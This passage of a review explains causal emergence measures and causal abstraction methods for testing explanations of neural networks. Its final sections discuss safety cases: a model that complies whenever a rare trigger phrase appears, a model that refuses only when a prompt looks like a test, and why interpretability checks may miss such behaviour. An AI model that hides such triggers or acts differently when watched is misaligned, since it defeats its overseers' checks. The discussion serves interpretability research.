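Searching the lattice is the main practical obstacle. Forty states can be grouped in more than 10³⁵ ways, so for networks of that size Jansma and Hoel repeatedly merge whichever pair of groups gives the highest CP, following several promising sequences of mergers. Hoel warns that a search can stop too early, at a scale that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. In the example of the two cycles, every possible first merger lowers the score, so a search that stopped there would miss the only emergent level.

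He has also tried a shortcut that avoids the search by using singular values, numbers that measure how strongly a matrix acts in different directions. In the preprint, this method found one large value for the system without intermediate structure and three positive values for the system with it, which broadly agrees with the full analysis. But two eight-state examples are a weak test. Hoel hopes to apply the theory to deep neural networks, where a layer of 20 neurons, each either on or off, has more than a million states.

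## Synergy, dynamical independence and causal closure

EI and CP treat the state of a whole system as a single cause. Other researchers compare a macroscale with the system's separate parts, or ask whether its future can be predicted from the macroscale alone, without microscale detail. Their measures can give different results even for a very small system. One example is a pair of binary digits that change at random at every step but keep the same parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd). So 00 and 11 each lead to 00 or 11 with equal probability, while 01 and 10 each lead to 01 or 10.

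### Prediction beyond the parts

Someone who knows only one of the two digits can predict nothing about this system. The next value of each digit is random, and the next parity is as likely to be even as odd. But someone who knows the parity can predict the next parity with certainty. *Reconciling emergences* builds its definition of causal emergence on this contrast. A feature V of a system is emergent if it gives information about the system's future that no single part gives. The paper offers a simple test:

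Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum, over all parts, of I(part now; V next)

If Ψ is above zero, V is emergent. Here the current parity gives 1 bit of information about the next parity, and each digit on its own gives none, so Ψ is 1 bit.

The theory behind the test is partial information decomposition, which divides up the information that several sources carry about a target. With two sources there are four portions:

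- redundancy, which either source provides alone
- information that only the first source provides
- information that only the second source provides
- synergy, which neither source provides without the other

If the target is the exclusive-or of two random digits, for example, all the information is synergy. Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns, so another formula has to define one of them. Researchers have proposed many such formulas but have not agreed on one. Ψ avoids the problem because it uses only ordinary mutual information.

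*Reconciling emergences* proves that a system has an emergent feature if and only if its parts carry synergy about its future. A researcher can therefore check whether a system could have emergent features before proposing any. The definition also extends to groups of parts. For example, if ten digits keep their parity and are otherwise random, even nine of them together give no information about the next parity.

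The paper distinguishes two kinds of emergence. In causal decoupling, a collective feature predicts a future collective feature. The parity of two digits is a pure case when it predicts its own next value but not that of either digit, and the paper compares such a feature to a "statistical ghost". In downward causation, a collective feature predicts the future of a particular part. For example, if parity determines the next value of the first digit while the second is always random, neither digit alone helps predict the first digit's next value, but parity predicts it perfectly.

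This claim is much weaker than the name suggests. The first digit just becomes the exclusive-or of the two digits, which an ordinary logic gate can compute, and the complete microstate predicts the result just as well as parity does. The theory requires this, because it counts V as supervenient only if V adds nothing to predictions made from the complete state. The paper suggests that its theory shows how a supervenient feature can have irreducible causal power, but "irreducible" here means irreducible to the parts taken singly or in small groups. Kim's exclusion argument compares a higher-level cause with the whole physical state beneath it, so a positive Ψ does not affect it.

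### Dynamical independence

Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth do compare the macroscale with the complete microstate. In their theory, a macro variable V is dynamically independent of the microscale X if

I(X now; V next | V now) = 0

Someone who already knows V learns nothing more about the next value of V by looking at X. For systems with memory, this covers the past values of V and X as well as the present ones. Parity meets this condition because the next parity doesn't depend on whether the present state is 00 or 11.

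An earlier version of the idea appeared in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) under the name "causal independence". A variable X Granger-causes Y if X's past improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. The paper proposed looking for macro variables that the microscale Granger-causes as little as possible. It noted that several macro variables may be more independent together than any of them is alone.

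Seth had also proposed G-emergence, which requires the microscale to help predict the macroscale. Dynamical independence requires this contribution to be zero, so no variable can satisfy both. Each captures something people mean by emergence, since an emergent feature is supposed to depend on its parts and also have some autonomy from them.

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) noted that researchers had applied Barnett and Seth's framework only to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes.

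### Causal and computational closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare self-contained macroscales to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what individual electrons in the transistors are doing.

Causal closure can be defined exactly by comparing two models that predict the macroscale's future, one from the macroscale's own history and the other from the microscale's history. Each model groups together all the histories that lead to the same predictions, and these groups are its causal states. The macroscale is causally closed if the two models' causal states match, which means that every microscale difference that matters for predicting the macroscale's future is visible at the macroscale.

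Rosas and colleagues prove that causal closure is equivalent to information closure, the condition behind dynamical independence. This is surprising at first, because causal closure concerns the structure of two models and information closure only how much information they carry. The two conditions are equivalent because merging two histories with different predictions always loses information. If the macroscale predicts its own future as well as the microscale predicts it, it cannot have merged any such histories.

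In a three-state system, grouping states 1 and 2 satisfies closure exactly when both have the same chance of moving to state 3. The three-state system for which EI gives a bad grouping fails this test, because those chances are 0 and 0.2. The four-state chain passes the corresponding test, because none of states 1, 2 and 3 can move to state 4. This condition also removes the ambiguity and the mismatch over time that Eberhardt and Lee objected to.

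Computational closure is weaker, requiring only that the macroscale's own model be a coarse-graining of the microscale's own model. Suppose that states 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the states are grouped into {1,2} and {3,4}. If all four states are equally common, the sequence of groups looks like a series of coin tosses. The best model of coin tosses has only one causal state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of any other model, so the grouping is computationally closed. But it is not causally closed, because anyone who knows the microstate can predict the next group with certainty.

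Some natural macroscales are closed. In a standard model of diffusion, molecules move at random between two chambers, one at a time. The number in the left chamber is closed because its future does not depend on which molecules are there. Another example is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores a set of patterns in the strengths of the connections between on-off neurons. The chance of each next state depends only on how closely the present activity resembles each stored pattern, so five numbers are enough to predict a network with five patterns, however many neurons it has. This is true because the connection strengths are computed directly from the patterns, so it may not hold for networks trained in other ways.

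Closure can also hold trivially. In the parity system, the first digit by itself is closed because nothing at either scale predicts its next value. Rosas and colleagues identify such cases by counting causal states, since a process with only one causal state is not computing anything.

They illustrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of binary digits that change by a fixed rule. Under one rule, each digit becomes the exclusive-or of itself and its two neighbours, and the row keeps its initial parity. Under another, each digit becomes the exclusive-or of itself and one neighbour, and parity is always even after a step. After one step, parity is constant under both rules, but it stores information about the starting row only under the first.

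The method is hard to apply to recordings of large systems because the models may need very many causal states. Rosas and colleagues leave efficient ways of estimating these states to future work.

### The parity system under each measure

If all four states of the parity system are equally common, the measures give these results:

| Measure | Comparison | Result for parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EI | Parity (1 bit) with the four states (1 bit) | No gain |
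| CP | Parity (1) with the four states (0.5) | Gain of 0.5 |
| Ψ | Parity (1 bit) with each digit alone (0 bits) | Emergent, by 1 bit |
| Dynamical independence | Information about the next parity from parity (1 bit) and from the complete state (1 bit) | Independent |
| Causal closure | Differences that matter to the next parity with differences visible in parity | Closed |

Parity and the complete microstate carry the same single bit about the future, so their EI is equal. Ψ shows a full bit of emergence because it compares parity with each digit separately. Parity gives more information than any single digit, but by the data processing inequality it cannot give more than the complete microstate if both comparisons use the same frequencies. CP is higher for parity only because its divisor is smaller. Dynamical independence and closure test only whether parity leaves out something relevant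 to its own future, not whether it provides any gain.

Small changes to the example separate the measures further. These figures again assume that all four states are equally common:

| System and macro variable | Ψ (bits) | Change in EI (bits) | Change in CP | Closed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits keep their parity; V is parity | 1 | 0 | +0.50 | Yes |
| The same system, with states renamed so that the first digit records parity; V is parity | 0 | 0 | +0.50 | Yes |
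| Neither digit ever changes; V is parity | 1 | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Parity persists always from 00, 80% of the time from 11, and 90% from 01 and 10; V is parity | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.24 | No |
| Digits keep their parity; V is the first digit | 0 | −1 | −0.50 | Yes, but only as noise |

Only the names of the states change in the second row, yet Ψ falls from 1 to 0 because a single digit now carries the parity. *Reconciling emergences* accepts that emergence, as it defines the term, always depends on how a system is divided into parts. That is reasonable for a flock of birds, where the parts are obvious, but it is a weakness where the division is arbitrary.

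The third row is more troubling because two digits that never change do not interact, yet their parity still has a Ψ of 1 bit. The paper's theorems support this result. In a system with stable statistics, any feature that is independent of each single part counts as emergent if it predicts its own future at all. A positive Ψ is therefore not evidence that the parts influence one another.

*Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* replaces EI with a measure of how close a system's dynamics are to being reversible, based on the singular values of its transition matrix. The parity system's four-state matrix has two singular values of 1 and two of 0, so it is not reversible. The state 00, for example, could have followed either 00 or 11. The two-state matrix for parity has two singular values of 1 and is perfectly reversible, so this measure also favours parity.

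### Emergence as a change in the kind of information

Thomas Varley and Hoel use information decomposition differently in *Emergence as the conversion of information*. They accept that a macroscale cannot carry more total information than the microscale, but argue that a larger share of its information can be synergistic.

Their test systems are networks of logic gates. With more than two sources, information no longer divides into just redundant, unique and synergistic parts, so they arrange the parts in layers from most redundant to most synergistic and calculate how much of the total lies in each layer. In one comparison, an exclusive-or gate is more synergistic than an equivalent circuit of simpler gates. In other networks, the total information is the same at both scales, but it is more synergistic at the macroscale.

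This directly answers the claim that a macroscale is at best a compressed description, since compression alone would not explain an increase in one kind of information. It does not explain why synergy should count as more causal than redundancy. The figures also depend on the formula that Varley and Hoel chose for redundancy, which critics say gives unintuitive results in some cases.

In *Reconciling emergences*, synergy among the microscale parts makes emergence possible. Varley and Hoel instead look for synergy among the elements of the macroscale, and parity has only one element, so it cannot have any. A system can therefore be a perfect example of emergence on one account and not qualify on the other.

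### Estimating Ψ from data

Unlike EI and CP, Ψ requires only the relation between V and each part, which researchers can estimate from recordings. *Reconciling emergences* applies Ψ to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, in which some patterns move across the grid like particles. Two particles collided on a grid of 225 cells, and V listed the types of particle present. Ψ was 0.58 between the starting state and the state 1,000 steps later, so the types of particle predicted the outcome better than the sum of what each cell predicted on its own.

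The paper also analyses recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque reaching for objects. A trained algorithm used the signals to predict the position of the monkey's wrist, and the prediction served as V. Ψ was 1.275 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. The paper presents this as a proof of concept. The result shows that the signals together carry information about movement that they do not carry individually, but the example of the unchanging digits shows that this could happen even if the signals did not interact.

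A negative Ψ is inconclusive because the test subtracts shared information once for every part that has it. For example, suppose a system has ten parts with two binary digits each. The first digit is the same in all ten parts and never changes. The second digits are random except that their parity persists. If V consists of the common digit and the parity, V gives 2 bits about its own future, and each part gives 1 bit about that future, which is always the common digit. Ψ is therefore 2 − 10 = −8 bits, so the test misses the parity, which is the kind of feature it should find.

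Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct this by adding back what the test has subtracted too often. The simplest version is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × the information about the next V that all n parts share

In the example this gives −8 + 9 = 1 bit, which is the information in the parity. Further corrections account for information shared by all parts but one, then all but two, and so on, with each stage requiring more computation.

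Sas and colleagues tested the method on simulated flocks of ten birds, using the flock's centre as V. They varied how strongly the birds avoided their neighbours and ran 20 simulations at each setting. They also analysed six recordings of ten fish swimming in a shallow tank.

| Group | Ψ | Ψ after the simplest correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds with no avoidance, circling in a tight formation | −1.39 | 0.66 |
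| Birds with moderate avoidance, in loose flocks | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Birds with strong avoidance, almost random | 0.34 | barely changed |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The uncorrected test detects no emergence in the tightest flock or in the fish, although both visibly move as groups. The corrected test detects emergence in both, but it does not detect downward causation in the fish, for which the corresponding score stays negative.

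When Sas and colleagues applied every correction to the flocks, the ranking also changed. The tight formation now scored higher than the loose flocks, whereas earlier work had treated a peak at moderate avoidance as a sign that the measure was working. Sas and colleagues call the result unexpected and want more settings tested before drawing a firm conclusion. It is hard to say which ranking is right because nobody has an independent measurement of how emergent a flock is.

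The corrections also require choosing a formula for shared information, which Ψ was designed to avoid. Sas and colleagues take the smallest amount of information that any part provides and treat it as shared by all of them. For the fish, this amount is about 0.11, and the correction multiplies it by nine. If each fish provided a similar amount of different information, less of it would be counted twice and the correction would be too large. Sas and colleagues defend the formula by noting that it behaves much like the alternatives in systems whose variables follow bell curves. The method clearly removes a source of false negatives, but the size of the corrected scores is less certain.

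### Whether observed information can measure causation

Hoel objects that both Ψ and dynamical independence rely on mutual information, and therefore depend on how often each state occurs. In his example, each gate in a ring copies the one before it. The ring's state carries one bit of information per gate about its future if the ring starts in a random state, and none if every gate always starts at 0, but CP is 1 in both cases.

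The objection applies to Ψ. Each state of the four-state chain can be written as two binary digits, with state 4 as 11, and V can indicate whether the chain is in A or B. Ψ is then 0.19 bits if the four states are equally common, 0.08 bits if A and B are equally common, and 0 if the chain always starts in A.

*Reconciling emergences* accepts that "cause" means only predictive ability when the data come from passive observation, but adds that the same formulas work with data from interventions. It objects in turn that Hoel's uniform interventions may count transitions the system never makes. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) combines the two approaches by dividing EI into unique and synergistic contributions. In the parity system, the entire 1 bit of EI is synergistic, because setting one digit while the other is random has no effect on the next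 state.

Using observed frequencies removes the average gain in effective information, but *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found that some individual transitions still carried more information at the macroscale.

Hoel's objection has less force against closure. Rosas and colleagues show that if all microstates in a group have the same chance of moving to any given other group, closure holds whatever the starting frequencies are. This condition depends only on the transition matrix, as CP does. The difficulty returns when some variables are hidden, because a pattern that looks closed in the data may then break down under intervention. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat causal closure as only a best guess in such cases.

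He also argues that closure does not measure emergence, because it shows only that a macroscale is consistent with its microscale, not that it contributes anything. The example of the two unchanging digits supports him, since their parity is closed but produces no gain in EI or CP. But a gain in CP is not enough for someone who wants to control a system. If parity always persists from 00 but only 80% of the time from 11, CP rises by 0.24, yet setting the parity to even is ambiguous because the chance that it stays even depends on which of the two states the digits are in. If the macroscale is closed, setting the macrostate controls its future as fully as setting the microstate would.

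## Causal abstraction in neural networks

The future of a causally closed macroscale can be predicted from macroscale variables alone. Researchers want a similar kind of explanation for trained neural networks. They propose a short algorithm with a few understandable variables, then have to find out whether the network really reaches its answers that way. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense researchers already know every cause inside a network. Its weights and its activations (the numbers its neurons take on while it processes an input) fully account for each output. Researchers can also read and change them exactly, which nobody can do with an economy or the weather. But a short algorithm does more to help people understand the network than these details do, though it may be a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the network works.

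A program that adds two digits and a program that looks up the sum in a table always give the same answer, although they work differently. Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a simple one that requires interventions on the two models to give matching results, and not only that their answers match.

### Matching a network with an algorithm

A structural causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the others. An intervention overrides one variable's rule and leaves the others in place. A neural network is a structural causal model whose variables are its activations, and an algorithm is one whose variables are its intermediate results.

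To compare them, researchers need a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω that translates interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues stated the basic requirement in 2017. These two procedures must give the same result:

- intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the state it ends up in
- translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm, and let the algorithm run

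In symbols, τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i), for every intervention i that ω can translate.

In 2019 Beckers and Halpern defined a more demanding version, constructive abstraction. It assigns each of the algorithm's variables a separate group of network variables, and that group alone determines the variable's value. The explanation treats any network variables outside these groups as irrelevant.

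This requirement is met whenever the levels agree, even if the higher level is not causally stronger. For example, the parity of two digits that never change is a perfect abstraction of the pair, but it has no more EI or CP than the pair does. Conversely, the grouping with the highest EI can fail the requirement, as in the three-state system that counted against EI. An algorithm can therefore describe a network with complete accuracy without having more causal power than the network on any of Hoel's measures.

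Several levels of description can also be correct causal accounts of the same system. Geiger and colleagues note that if one model exactly abstracts a second, and the second exactly abstracts a third, then the first abstracts the third. A computer's operating system, machine code and circuits can all be correct causal accounts, and causal abstraction gives no rule for choosing one of them or dividing causal power among them.

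### Swapping activations in a network that adds

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test for the relation with an imaginary network that adds three digits, x, y and z. Someone suspects that it first computes x + y, stores the result at a location L1, and then adds z. The test is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another:

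1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4,5,6), and record the activations at L1.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (1,2,3), which normally gives 6.
3. During that second run, replace the activations at L1 with the recorded ones and let the network finish.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm. Its stored sum becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so it outputs 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network also outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed one test. That is weak evidence, because other hypotheses predict 12 as well. Changing the source to (4,5,9) separates some of them:

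| What L1 holds | Output with source (4,5,6) | Output with source (4,5,9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x alone | 9 | 9 |
| Information the network never uses | 6 | 6 |

Three digits give 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source inputs. If the network and the algorithm agree on every pair, and on the corresponding tests for the location that stores z, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

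A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. It can succeed even if the rest of the network ignores that information, whereas an interchange intervention detects only information that affects the output. This difference, shown in the last row of the table, is why researchers moved beyond probes.

Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, an early language model, which they had trained to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. BERT scored 88% on a difficult test, and an older type of network scored 46%. They compared both with an algorithm that works out the relation between matching phrases and combines the results. A real network was unlikely to agree with the algorithm on every swap, so they looked for the largest set of examples, out of 1,000, within which all swaps agreed. BERT matched the algorithm on sizeable sets,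 while the older network matched it only on much smaller ones. Probes found information about one phrase relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that BERT used.

Researchers now usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

### How researchers find the right activations

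In the adding example, the intermediate sum has its own location. Real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a small example of this, a network that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Two neurons in the middle store the inputs on axes rotated by 20°, so each neuron holds a mixture of the two.

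Suppose the base input is (0,1), the source input is (1,0), and a researcher wants to change only the first input. The algorithm predicts an output of 1, because both inputs are now 1. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source run into the base run gives 0, because the resulting pair of activations does not correspond to any input. If the researcher rotates the activations by 20° to undo the tilt, copies the first coordinate, and rotates back, the output is 1. The algorithm correctly describes the network, but the researcher can confirm this only by using the rotated coordinates.

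*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a way to learn such rotations. A researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number of coordinates for each variable. The search starts from an arbitrary rotation. It rotates the activations from a base run and a source run, swaps the chosen coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error. The network's weights never change. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as dividing the activations into a subspace for each variable of the algorithm and a leftover subspace that should have no effect on behaviour.

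The method found perfect alignments on two simple tasks, judging whether two things are equal and judging whether one word's meaning implies another's. The representation of the word relation could be decomposed into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality could not. A perfect alignment can therefore miss underlying structure. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates each variable needs, which makes the search practical for larger models such as Alpaca. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) instead trains the network itself until the results of its swaps match those of a chosen algorithm.

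### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a restricted kind of map, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require that restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the test becomes trivial. For any algorithm and any network, some map makes swaps on the two agree perfectly, as long as five assumptions hold:

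- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so no information about the input disappears.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The adding network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose it computes x + y first, but someone claims that it computes x + z first. Its activations identify all three digits, so a flexible enough map can calculate x + z from them, whether or not the network ever does. After a swap, the map turns the altered coordinates back into activations, and it can produce ones that make the rest of the network output whatever total the algorithm predicts. The swap then succeeds only because the map performs the computation that the explanation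 attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues show that computers can learn such maps in practice. In one experiment, a small network took two pairs of number lists and answered yes if the lists were equal in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. With rotations, the accuracy of two plausible algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, as earlier work had also found, but with more flexible maps it was close to perfect in every layer. Where the network appeared to store its intermediate results therefore depended on the choice of map. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights.

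The other experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learn this task. But flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on all four models before any training. Nobody would say that a model with random weights uses an algorithm for keeping track of names, so the maps must be responsible for the perfect score. (The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.)

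The problem resembles Franklin-Hall's objection about "a red target or a tickle", because people who can define a higher-level variable however they like can build one that fits.

### Ways to restrict the map

Sutter and colleagues discuss several responses. The simplest is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is reasonable if networks store information along straight lines, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. There is good evidence for it in many cases, but also strong evidence that some concepts are encoded in more complicated ways, which linear maps will miss.

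The results from Pythia offer some support for restricting the maps to linear ones. During the largest model's training, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, while the most flexible map scored close to 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot formalise the intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may learn part of the answer.

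Another response is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same tradeoff in probes for years and never agreed on how much weight to give each.

A more direct check is whether a map works on inputs unlike those used to find it. If a model has a variable for the order of two names, the map should work for any names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, accuracy was low. The flexible maps did work on new examples that resembled the training ones, so this check doesn't catch everything. The experiments also suggest repeating the search on a copy of the network with random weights as a simple control. If accuracy is just as high there, it is little evidence of what the trained network learned.

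### Ten systems with known explanations

It is hard to tell whether a test of explanations works on a real language model, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building ten systems that people already understand, including a gas of colliding particles that obeys a simple gas law, a predator-prey population, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote down the accepted high-level explanation and the map between levels, and made versions of these that were wrong in a known way.

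One study tested over thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Some check only whether the explanation reproduces the system's ordinary behaviour. Others compare how outputs respond to inputs, or what information internal states carry. The only measures that reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones were based on causal abstraction, and some measures of that kind also failed.

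Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the Causal Abstraction Error. In one version, the computer repeatedly sets a random selection of the explanation's variables to random values. It then picks a random microstate matching those values, runs both models, and measures how far apart the results are. The error is the average gap, so a perfect explanation scores zero. Because the microstate is random, the measure also penalises ambiguous interventions like those on total cholesterol.

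The measure differs from others in how it treats variables that the explanation leaves out. In some trials, the computer also disturbs these variables at random. The explanation implies that they make no difference, so any change in the result counts as an error. This is called testing for faithfulness.

They compared the measures on six small systems, each with a flaw that ordinary behaviour does not reveal:

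| Flaw in the explanation | Interchange accuracy | New measure without the left-out variables | Full measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An omitted resource affects the number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two omitted variables form a backup route to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The intermediate variable has the wrong value, and a later step compensates | Missed | Caught | Caught |
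| A variable that has no effect on the output appears as its cause | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The explanation is wrong only about a state that never arises naturally | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| The output depends on the intermediate variable, but the explanation says it depends directly on the input | Missed | Caught | Caught |

A numerical example shows the third flaw. Suppose the system doubles its input and adds 3, while the explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of the result, and adds 3. Their outputs always match, even after a swap: if the source input is 2, the system's intermediate value is 4 and the explanation's is 6, and both lead to 7. Interchange accuracy compares only outputs, so it doesn't detect the difference. But setting the intermediate value directly to 6 in both makes the system output 9, while the explanation still predicts 7.

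The second flaw is more worrying for safety. The system normally copies its input to its output through an intermediate variable, as the explanation describes. But the output also switches on whenever two variables that the explanation omits differ. No test can reveal this unless it changes at least one of those two variables. An explanation of why a model refuses harmful requests could similarly be correct about one route to refusal or compliance and overlook another.

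The benchmark is good evidence that a test should include the omitted variables, though this evidence comes mostly from the logic circuit, a network of genes, and the small systems in the table. In eight of the ten main systems, the explanation leaves no omitted variables to disturb. Disturbing omitted variables can also make a correct explanation look worse by pushing a system into states it would never normally reach, as happened to some extent with the fifth flaw. This could be a bigger problem in a language model, where an explanation of one behaviour leaves out nearly all the neurons, and random noise in them might disrupt everything the model does.

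The measure also takes the map as given, so it does not solve the problem Sutter and colleagues identified. Méloux and colleagues say someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass. They think three features of their approach make this harder: each variable of the system can belong to only one variable of the explanation, the test covers the variables left out, and the test changes several variables at once.

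When an explanation has several levels, its total error is at most the sum of the errors at each step between levels, under certain conditions on how the interventions are sampled. For example, if an account of a network in terms of features has an error of 0.02, and an account of those features in terms of goals has an error of 0.03, then the account of the network in terms of goals has an error of at most 0.05.

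### The cost of finding rare errors

About 30 interventions were enough to tell valid from invalid explanations in most of the systems, though the gas needed more. The invalid explanations were wrong fairly often, so Méloux and colleagues also tested a rarer error. They compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list and paired them with an explanation that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest, which happens once in ℓ times for a list of length ℓ. Detecting the error with 95% reliability took about 2.5 × ℓ interventions.

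In general, if an explanation is wrong on a fraction p of the tested cases, finding the error takes on the order of 1/p interventions. The size of the network does not matter. This is encouraging for large models, but less so for rare errors. If interventions are independent and any disagreement is obvious, the numbers are as follows:

| Share of cases where the explanation is wrong | Interventions for a 95% chance of finding an error | Chance that 30 interventions find one |
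| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 0.003% |

The errors that matter most for alignment may well be near the bottom of this table. Suppose developers explain a model's behaviour as "if the request is harmful, refuse", but the model complies whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, found in one test prompt out of a million. Thirty interventions would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the explanation would pass. If the phrase were equally common in use and the model answered 100 million prompts a day, the explanation would be wrong about 100 times daily. Three million automated tests might be affordable, but not if a person had to judge each result.

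An average also hides rare errors, even serious ones. In their comparison of measures, Méloux and colleagues expected a valid explanation to score no more than 0.10 and an invalid one at least 0.15. An explanation that is completely wrong in one case out of a thousand and perfect in the rest would score about 0.001, so it would easily count as valid. Earlier researchers used the largest error, which would expose such a case if it was among those tested. Méloux and colleagues chose the average because it is easier to estimate from a sample.

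The fraction p depends on how the tests are chosen. If no test contains the dangerous phrase, p is zero and no number of tests is enough. But interventions can make a rare state common. In the fifth of the small systems, no input produces the state for which the explanation is wrong, but the intermediate variable has only four possible values, so random interventions reach that state quickly. If developers suspected that a model had an internal variable for "the special phrase is present", they could switch it on directly instead of waiting for the phrase to appear. This works only for variables that someone has thought to look for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that future work should choose interventions adaptively, concentrating on those most likely to expose an error.

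### What an intervention can support

Even a well-designed test supports only some of the claims that people make from it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Pearl's hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactuals to match claims about language models with the evidence for them. They take refusal as an example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
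| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | Someone can read refusal from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism for refusal, or it will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) |
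| On one prompt that got past the model, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often present evidence from one row as if it supported a claim from a lower row. For instance, many studies find a circuit, a small part of a network that seems to carry out some task, by disabling it and watching the behaviour change. This shows that disabling the circuit has an effect on the prompts tested, but it doesn't rule out that another part of the network could do the same job. The backup route in Méloux and colleagues' second small system is one such part.

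A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, and can therefore use interchange interventions to answer some questions about individual cases directly. Most things that scientists study don't allow this kind of comparison. A doctor, for example, can't give the same patient both a drug and a placebo at the same moment. Claims about prompts and interventions that nobody has tried are much harder to justify, and developers rely on those claims when they release a model.

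Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions would measure it, and which other explanations would fit the same results. They compare these competing explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Sutter and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which many algorithms fitted the same network.

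Swapping activations between runs could fail to distinguish algorithms that have very different consequences for safety. One model might refuse a request because it is harmful, and another because the prompt looks like a test. If every prompt in an experiment is either a harmful request that looks like a test or a harmless one that does not, the swaps would give the same results for both models. To tell the models apart, a researcher would need prompts that only one of them would refuse, such as a harmful request that does not look like a test.

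## Agents and goals as higher-level causes

People often explain an AI system's behaviour by its goals. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, who use causal models to study AI safety, take such explanations literally and describe a goal-directed system as one whose goals cause its behaviour. But they define an agent more cautiously, as a system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. This definition leaves open whether the goal causes the behaviour or is only a useful way to predict it.

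### Hoel's argument that agents are real

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared Romeo with iron filings. Romeo moves towards Juliet as filings move towards a magnet, but filings just press against anything that blocks them, while Romeo soon finds a way over or around a wall. Hoel's 2017 essay *Agent Above, Atom Below* quotes this passage. Hoel rejects the reductionist view that Romeo's desire only summarises what the atoms in and around him do and is not the real cause of his climbing. He told Quanta Magazine that "causal emergence is a way of claiming that your agent description is really real."

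One of his reasons is that descriptions of people are more reliable than descriptions of their atoms. He says that noise might make it impossible to work out your atomic state at midnight from your atomic state at noon, but that he could easily tell from a psychological description that you would be asleep.

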